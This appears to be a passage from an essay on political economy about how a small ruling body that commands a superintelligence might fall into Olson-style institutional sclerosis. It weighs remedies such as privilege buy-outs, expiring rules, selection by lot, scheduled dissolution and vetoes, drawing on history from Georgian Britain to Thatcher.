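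The members could also end the competition between provinces. Suppose people move from eleven provinces to the four best governed ones. The members from those eleven now have shrinking populations and embarrassed governors, and they need only eight votes to close the borders. The better the competition works, the more members may want to stop it. They could reform their own provinces instead, but closing the borders is quicker and doesn't offend local guilds.

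The American states show another limit of competition. They have long competed for workers and firms, yet Olson found more union members and slower growth in the older ones. If he was right, competition gave people somewhere better to go but didn't rid the old states of their interest groups. The body might therefore do more good by opening new provinces with no standing orders than by asking old ones to reform. But new provinces need land, and others will already have claims to most of it.

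### The case for having no rival

Losing competition could still be better on balance, because rivalry between states rewards strength and often nothing else. Levine and Modica (2013) argue in *Anti-Malthus* that conflict favours societies that produce a large surplus and direct it to state power, rather than those with the highest welfare or output per person. Young, in *Testing Tilly*, finds statistical support for the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's claim that war makes strong states. But a strong state may collect taxes and move armies efficiently without restraining its guilds.

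War would also be far more dangerous between rulers who each had a superintelligence. Suppose two such rulers have a one in a thousand chance each year of fighting a war that kills nearly everyone. Over three hundred years, the chance of such a war is about 26 per cent. If sclerosis makes a very rich world a tenth poorer than it could have been, most people would sensibly accept that loss to avoid the risk. The figures are invented, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of them as long as decay costs people only money.

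The absence of outside rivals becomes harder to defend if the rulers turn cruel or stop caring whether their subjects live. In 1994, rebels who had found refuge in Uganda overthrew the government of Rwanda and ended a genocide. Levine and Modica mention this case in *Survival of the Weakest* as an example of what outsiders can do. Under a body with no rival, there would be no outside country where such rebels could find refuge.

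## Whether the body could cure itself

Olson thought a society could cure its sclerosis without a war. If people came to accept his diagnosis, he wrote in Resources, national leaders could simply repeal all special-interest legislation and apply the antitrust laws to every group that fixed prices or wages. The commanding body could do this with eight votes in an afternoon. But Olson's argument alone would probably not persuade the members, since many owe their seats to the groups that would lose. To cure itself, the body must either offer those groups enough to accept reform or remove their privileges without their consent.

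### Paying the holders of a privilege

Suppose the physicians' rule is worth 10 units a year to the physicians and costs everyone else 30. If the others pay the physicians 15 a year to give it up, the physicians gain 5 and the others gain 15. Any price between 10 and 30 leaves both sides better off.

Governments have made such bargains, which pay the people who can obstruct a reform whether or not they deserve the money. In 1833 the British Parliament voted £20 million, about 40 per cent of a year's public spending, to compensate slave owners in the colonies for abolition. The people they had enslaved got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

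The bargain can fail because the physicians have nothing left to withhold once they give up their rule, and the others may then stop paying them. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) centers on this problem. If such a theorem held, people with power would always agree on the most productive policy and then divide the gains, much as Wittman supposed. Acemoglu replies that no outside authority can force the holders of political power to keep a promise. A court can make a shopkeeper pay his debts, but it would have to rely on the government's own officers to enforce a ruling against the government.

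Even a small risk of a broken promise can prevent the deal. Suppose the physicians think their rule is safe and value each year's income 5 per cent less than the previous year's. They would refuse 15 a year if they thought the yearly chance of the payments stopping for good was above about one in forty. They would refuse even 30, which leaves the others no gain, if that chance were above one in eleven.

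A single payment in advance moves the risk to those who pay it. The physicians' rule is worth about 200 to them today, so the others might offer a lump sum of 300. But the physicians could take the money and start lobbying for a new rule the next day.

Laboratory evidence supports Acemoglu's reasoning. In the experiment reported in *The Political Coase Theorem*, players reached better results when they had more ways to commit. This held even when some players could commit more easily than others, and when using those commitments required a shift in political power.

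### Not knowing who will lose

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) describes another obstacle, which can stop a reform even if everyone is honest. In its example, 40 per cent of people work in an industry that will certainly gain from a reform. The other 60 per cent work in one that will shrink, but a third of them will move to the growing industry and gain too, so 60 per cent of the population will end up better off. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2.

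However, nobody in the shrinking industry knows which workers will move. Each has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing the same amount, which is an average loss of about 0.067. So they all vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 to 40.

The commanding body of fifteen can divide in the same proportions. Six members know they will gain from a reform, and three of the other nine will also gain but can't know it in advance. The reform gets six votes, although nine members would have gained from it.

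Uncertainty can also help an unpopular reform to pass, if many people wrongly expect to gain. But voters can repeal such a reform once they discover that they have lost, whereas if they reject a reform, they never learn whether they would have gained. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore expect uncertainty to favour existing arrangements on balance. They think uncertainty explains why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opposed freer trade until authoritarian governments imposed it, and then became its firmest defenders. A comment on their paper, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), adds that reforms may last longer than Fernandez and Rodrik suggest, because people move into the work that a reform favours and then vote to keep the reform.

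The superintelligence could presumably tell the nine members how each of them would fare, and the reform would then get nine votes instead of six. It would also warn members who were about to vote for a reform that would ruin them. Better forecasts should therefore help a reform when many members don't know they would gain from it, and hurt it when many don't know they would lose.

### Promises that the superintelligence enforces

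The commanding body could solve Acemoglu's problem by ordering the superintelligence to pay the physicians 15 a year and to ignore any later order to stop. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that groups that disagree but are willing to compromise could build AI systems that embody the compromise and have the power to enforce it.

Enforceable promises would also help the nine members who can't tell whether a reform will hurt them. Suppose each winner gains 1 unit and each loser loses 1. If each of the nine winners hands over 0.7 as promised, each of the six losers will receive 1.05, slightly more than they lost. Fernandez and Rodrik doubt that such schemes can work, because the winners will be a majority after the reform and can cancel the payments. The winners couldn't do this if the superintelligence enforced their promises.

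But the physicians' friends could use the same power to make the physicians' rule permanent. They may even want to do this before selling it, because it raises the price they can ask. If the rule has a 2 per cent chance of repeal each year, it is worth about 140 to the physicians, compared with 200 if nobody can repeal it. If the sale then falls through, everyone is left with a permanent rule.

A buy-out needs a much shorter promise. On the same assumptions, 15 a year for 23 years is worth slightly more to the physicians than 10 a year for ever. The body could therefore limit binding orders to payments lasting at most 25 years, which would allow a buy-out without letting anyone entrench a licence. The body would still need to discourage groups from acquiring new privileges just to sell them, perhaps by refusing to buy out any privilege granted after a certain date.

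### How Parliament turned against privileges

Britain during the Industrial Revolution may be the best-documented peaceful precedent. Mokyr and Nye (2007), in *Distributional Coalitions, the Industrial Revolution, and the Origins of Economic Growth*, argue that the country dismantled many of its privileges gradually, and that shocks of the kind Olson described were neither necessary nor sufficient. But their account begins with a shock. Olson had pointed to the civil wars and the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, and Mokyr and Nye agree that the revolution left Parliament with undisputed power to make law.

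They call Parliament a "meta-institution" because it wrote the rules for changing other institutions. It passed about 20 acts a year under the last two kings before the revolution, 70 a year from 1689 to 1714, and 209 a year from 1760 to 1800. Most of these acts served a particular place or estate, and politicians practically sold them. So at first, rent-seeking only moved from the towns to Parliament.

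But a parliament that could easily grant privileges could also withdraw them. Parliament passed the Calico Act in 1721 to protect wool and silk producers from competition, and repealed it in 1774. In 1776 it refused a petition from wool workers to suppress the spinning jenny. In 1814 it repealed the Statute of Artificers, which had restricted entry to trades for 250 years. The commanding body has the same undisputed authority, so it too could undo a privilege without first winning a constitutional struggle.

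Landowners dominated Parliament and might have blocked all this. Mokyr and Nye argue that they accepted it because they profited. Their land near towns, coal mines and sources of water power gained value. Between the revolution and 1800 the government's income grew nearly five times as fast as the economy, but land tax receipts hardly changed, because consumers paid most of the increase through excises and customs. Landowners also kept the Corn Laws, which protected them from imported grain, until 1846.

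In effect, the landowners received a very large buy-out that nobody had negotiated. Small farmers, cottage workers and independent artisans often lost their living and received nothing. Most workers had no vote, and Parliament restricted their unions in the 1790s.

The industrial economy eventually destroyed the landowners' political dominance. According to Mokyr and Nye, the landowners either didn't see this coming or didn't think it important. The commanding body might find it hard to be as unaware or unconcerned, because a member could ask the superintelligence how a reform would affect his family's rank in a hundred years and vote against it if that rank would fall.

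Parliament later made it harder for its members to trade favours. Until 1844, members with a direct interest in a private bill often sat on the committee that examined it. The House of Commons then began putting impartial members on its railway committees, and in 1855 it did the same for all private bills. Each member had to declare that neither he nor his constituents had an interest in the bill. The fifteen could adopt a similar rule, but two of them could get around it by voting for each other's friends.

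#### The part played by rivals

Foreign rivals influenced British reform. Most eighteenth-century taxes paid for wars or the debts from earlier wars, so the government had a strong reason to want a thriving national trade it could tax. In 1806 a parliamentary committee defended machinery in the wool industry partly on the grounds that powerful nations around Britain were building up their own manufactures.

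Yet war also delayed reform. Britain had begun to free its foreign trade in the 1780s, but the wars with France interrupted this for more than twenty years. Many of the largest repeals came after 1815, when lower military spending made it easier to cut tariffs. Competition may have mattered most at the start, when it gave the government a reason to favour national trade over local monopolies.

Mokyr and Nye also argue that ideas mattered. By the 1780s, writers such as Adam Smith had persuaded leading politicians that trade could benefit both sides and that monopolies were harmful. Ideas like these could reach the fifteen members even if the body had no rival, as long as the people it governed were free to publish.

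### Britain after 1979

Rosser considers modern Britain a counterexample to Olson. Britain was Olson's main case of decline, but Margaret Thatcher's government was beginning to transform it as his book came out. Rosser concludes that a democracy can break the power of interest groups without an invasion or a violent revolution, and he notes that Olson largely avoided the case in his later work. In Resources, Olson had still counted Thatcher's Britain among the failures, but he was writing too early to judge the results.

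Thatcher's governments made unions hold ballots before strikes, defeated the coal miners in a strike that lasted about a year, and sold state companies such as British Telecom and British Gas. Unemployment rose above three million during this period. Economists still argue about how much these policies improved growth, but they weakened several groups that had looked immovable in the 1970s.

Rosser's account of the case leaves out foreign competition, which is an important omission. British voters could see that West Germany and France had become richer. British firms had faced more continental competition since the country joined the Common Market in 1973, and the government had needed an International Monetary Fund loan in 1976. Voters replaced the government in 1979, after a winter of strikes.

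Thatcher's Britain is good evidence against the claim that only upheaval can break coalitions, but pressure from richer neighbours, lenders and voters helped her. The commanding body has no richer neighbours, no lenders and perhaps no voters, so we can infer little from her example about whether it could cure itself.

### Rules that expire

The body could instead write a remedy into its rules while it is still young. For example, it could make every standing order lapse after twenty years unless eight members vote to renew it. The superintelligence would track the expiry dates, so no member would have to start a fight with the physicians.

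Suppose five members support the physicians' rule, four oppose it, and six don't care enough to vote. If the rule has no expiry date, it survives, because a proposal to repeal it gets only four votes. If it has one, it lapses, because a proposal to renew it gets only five. The expiry date would make little difference if all fifteen always voted, because a majority that opposed the rule could have repealed it anyway.

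A body that grants two privileges a decade and never ends any would have a hundred in force after five centuries. Expiry dates could greatly reduce that number. If each privilege must be renewed every twenty years and a quarter of renewals fail, the number levels off at 16. If only one in twenty fails, it levels off at 80.

A coalition would probably first try to combine its renewal with something everyone needs. The six members who don't care about physicians still want their water supply to continue, so they would vote for an order that renewed both. Eight members could also suspend the expiry rule altogether. In 1976 Colorado passed a law that made state agencies expire unless the legislature renewed them. Dozens of other American states copied it, but several later repealed or suspended their versions.

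Some members might like expiry dates for a bad reason, because the physicians would have to return every twenty years with favours to offer.

Expiry dates can also prevent reform. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, workers must pay to prepare for a new industry, and some reforms that workers would accept as permanent fail if workers expect them to be temporary. Suppose retraining costs a worker 12 units and raises his income by 1 unit a year while the reform lasts. He gains 8 units from a twenty-year reform but loses 2 from a ten-year one. The body could let privileges expire and make their repeal permanent, but eight members would then decide which orders counted as privileges.

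### Rotation and selection by lot

Rotation moves people out of a post before they can build lasting alliances in it. The member responsible for medicine might take over responsibility for the coast after three years, and the superintelligence would stop accepting his medical orders on the scheduled date. That would give him little time to become the physicians' protector.

Two members could easily get around this by agreeing to look after each other's friends when they swapped posts. Eight members could also postpone every move "during the present emergency" and keep declaring new emergencies.

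Rotation can also strengthen the people who don't rotate. Imperial China moved its magistrates every few years and barred them from serving in their home provinces, which left many of them dependent on permanent local clerks who knew the district. A new member of the commanding body could consult the superintelligence if the rules allowed it, so he would depend less on the physicians for advice.

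Selection by lot would stop groups from choosing the members. If the superintelligence drew all fifteen members at random from the adult population, a group that made up a tenth of that population would have about one chance in 30,000 of getting eight or more seats. Ancient Athens filled its council of five hundred this way every year, and no citizen could serve on it more than twice.

The obvious way for the old families to respond to a lottery is to change who may enter it. If a new rule limited the draw to three thousand "qualified" people, half of them from those families, the families would have an even chance of a majority. From 1268, Venice chose its head of state through several alternating rounds of lot and election, which made the result hard to fix. But the names came from a council that the leading families largely closed to newcomers from 1297.

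Choosing members by lot also does nothing to stop lobbying after the draw. The winners would owe nobody their seats, but interest groups would soon court fifteen strangers who had suddenly gained power over everything. Sitting members would also have a strong motive to abolish the draw before they lost their own seats, and any eight of them could do so.

### Dissolution on a fixed date

A scheduled dissolution would imitate an upheaval without the violence. Every fifty years, say, all standing orders would lapse on the same day, all fifteen members would leave, and people with no connection to them would found a new body.

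Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison in 1789. He thought every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years, because one generation had no right to bind the next. He argued that a power of repeal was not enough, since factions gain control of assemblies and bribery corrupts them. Madison replied that property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and that people who wanted to revive the old laws would struggle violently with those who wanted new ones.

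In a body that commands a superintelligence, a gap between one set of rulers and the next would be especially dangerous, because whoever gave the first new order could take everything. The founders would therefore have to specify in advance who takes over, and any coalition would gain the most by influencing that rule. Departing members would also have a strong incentive to loot in their last year.

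A coalition would probably start well before the dissolution, turning its privilege into something that would survive it. The old families might exchange their reserved share of the coast for ordinary title deeds, so the next body would have to confiscate their property to undo the privilege. If nothing else worked, eight members could cancel the dissolution the day before.

If dissolving the body cured its sclerosis, it would also end the continuity that the imagined case assumes, so in a sense the remedy would replace the body.

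### A founding order against privilege

The founders could go further and order the superintelligence to repeal any privilege that harms others more than it benefits its holders. The superintelligence would find the physicians' rule, compare its harm of 30 with its benefit of 10, and repeal it without any member having to propose the repeal.

Much would depend on how the order defined a privilege. The physicians would say that their rule protects patients, and sometimes such a rule does. If the order covered every restriction that raises anyone's income, it might end a rule that let only trained people handle dangerous germs, because that rule raised their pay. A vaguer definition would avoid this mistake but leave more to interpretation.

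Finnveden and colleagues describe one way an institution could interpret an old goal. It could store a mind that understands the goal, start a fresh copy for each hard case, and ask it to judge. It could also give several copies different summaries of the facts, to check that the order of the arguments didn't decide the answer. A judge stored by the founders would have no obligations to any living physician.

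After three hundred years, however, the judge would have to learn a great deal before it understood the case. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a sensible decision can sound terrible in a summary that leaves something out. If members chose what the judge heard, a coalition would concentrate on shaping the summary. It would have an even better opportunity at the founding, when it could ask for a "public safety" exception and later describe its privilege as public safety.

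The founders would also have to decide whether the living members could suspend the order. If eight members could suspend it, the physicians would only need to win over eight members. If nobody could, the superintelligence would keep repealing even rules that every living person wanted to keep, and the remedy for sclerosis would itself be a deliberate lock-in.

### Who can amend the cure

Anyone who can amend a device of this kind can also disable it, but if nobody can amend it, it becomes one more rigid rule. Requiring twelve votes to change the expiry rule only postpones the problem, because a coalition can then try to change the twelve-vote requirement.

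The body could choose something between these extremes. It might delay any change to the expiry rule, or to the delay itself, by twenty years. With twenty-year terms, every member who voted for the change would have left before it took effect, so none of them could use it to protect their own bargains in office. Their families or professions might still benefit, and the body would have to live with any mistake in the rule for twenty years, though not for ever.

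Another possibility is to give people outside the body the power to amend its rules. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting. If only a vote of the whole population could suspend the expiry rule, the physicians would have to persuade millions of people who pay for their privilege. Many of those people would know little about the privilege, for the reasons Olson gave, but they would still be harder to win over than eight members of the body.

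This would take some power away from the fifteen, who would be unlikely to give it up once they had bargains to protect. The founders might agree more readily, especially if they didn't yet know which groups would have allies on the body in a hundred years. The best time to adopt any of these devices is therefore before sclerosis begins, even though they seem least necessary then.

### Purges

Olson's theory seems to imply a much uglier remedy. If old coalitions slow a society and their destruction speeds it up, a ruler could destroy them himself. Olson thought that Soviet managers colluded less while Stalin's terror lasted, and that the Cultural Revolution had cleared away entrenched groups in China. He was explaining how these economies performed, not recommending terror.

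Soviet records show about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938 alone. Estimates of deaths in the Cultural Revolution range from several hundred thousand to about two million, and many more people were imprisoned, beaten or exiled. Even by Olson's account, the economic benefit didn't last long after the terror ended, and if Woodruff is right about the ministries under Stalin, the purges helped the economy even less than Olson thought.

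A purge would make even less sense under the commanding body. Stalin could claim that only a purge would make managers reveal what their factories could produce, but the commanding body can already get that information from the superintelligence. Killing the physicians would also leave their rule in force. Eight members who can order a purge can instead repeal the rule, which would do more good without physically harming anyone.

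If eight members purged the other seven, the body would only exchange sclerosis for rule by one faction.

### The case for leaving the body slow

The difficulty of getting the body to act also makes it harder for the body to do harm. No soldiers, clerks or judges are in a position to refuse a cruel order, so disagreement among its fifteen members may be the only thing that can stop a cruel proposal from being carried out.

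Vetoes can block abuses much more effectively than they block good reforms. If fifteen parties each hold a veto and decide independently, a useful reform that each would accept nine times in ten passes about one time in five. An abusive order that each would accept half the time passes about once in 33,000 attempts. Founders who feared their successors might reasonably give up four useful reforms out of five for that protection.

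The protection depends on at least one party with a veto caring about the victims. If an order would hurt only the weaver and her neighbours, and none of the fifteen parties cares about them, each party may accept it nine times in ten. It would then pass as easily as the useful reform.

Slowness is also worth much less when the existing rules are unjust. The US House of Representatives passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, and each time southern senators used the Senate's rules to block the bill. The senators said they were defending states' rights against federal power, but the people who needed protection were the victims of mobs. Lynching became a specific federal crime only in 2022.

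A slow body is a reasonable choice if its existing orders are tolerable and its members are more likely to make things worse than better. But if an old order confines the weaver to her province, every extra veto makes it harder for her to leave.

The body could try requiring eleven votes for a new order and only five to repeal an old one. This would make it hard to introduce new abuses and easy to remove old privileges. But some old orders protect people. Five members who wanted the weaver's land could repeal the order that supplies her province with water, and the other ten could not restore it without an eleventh vote.
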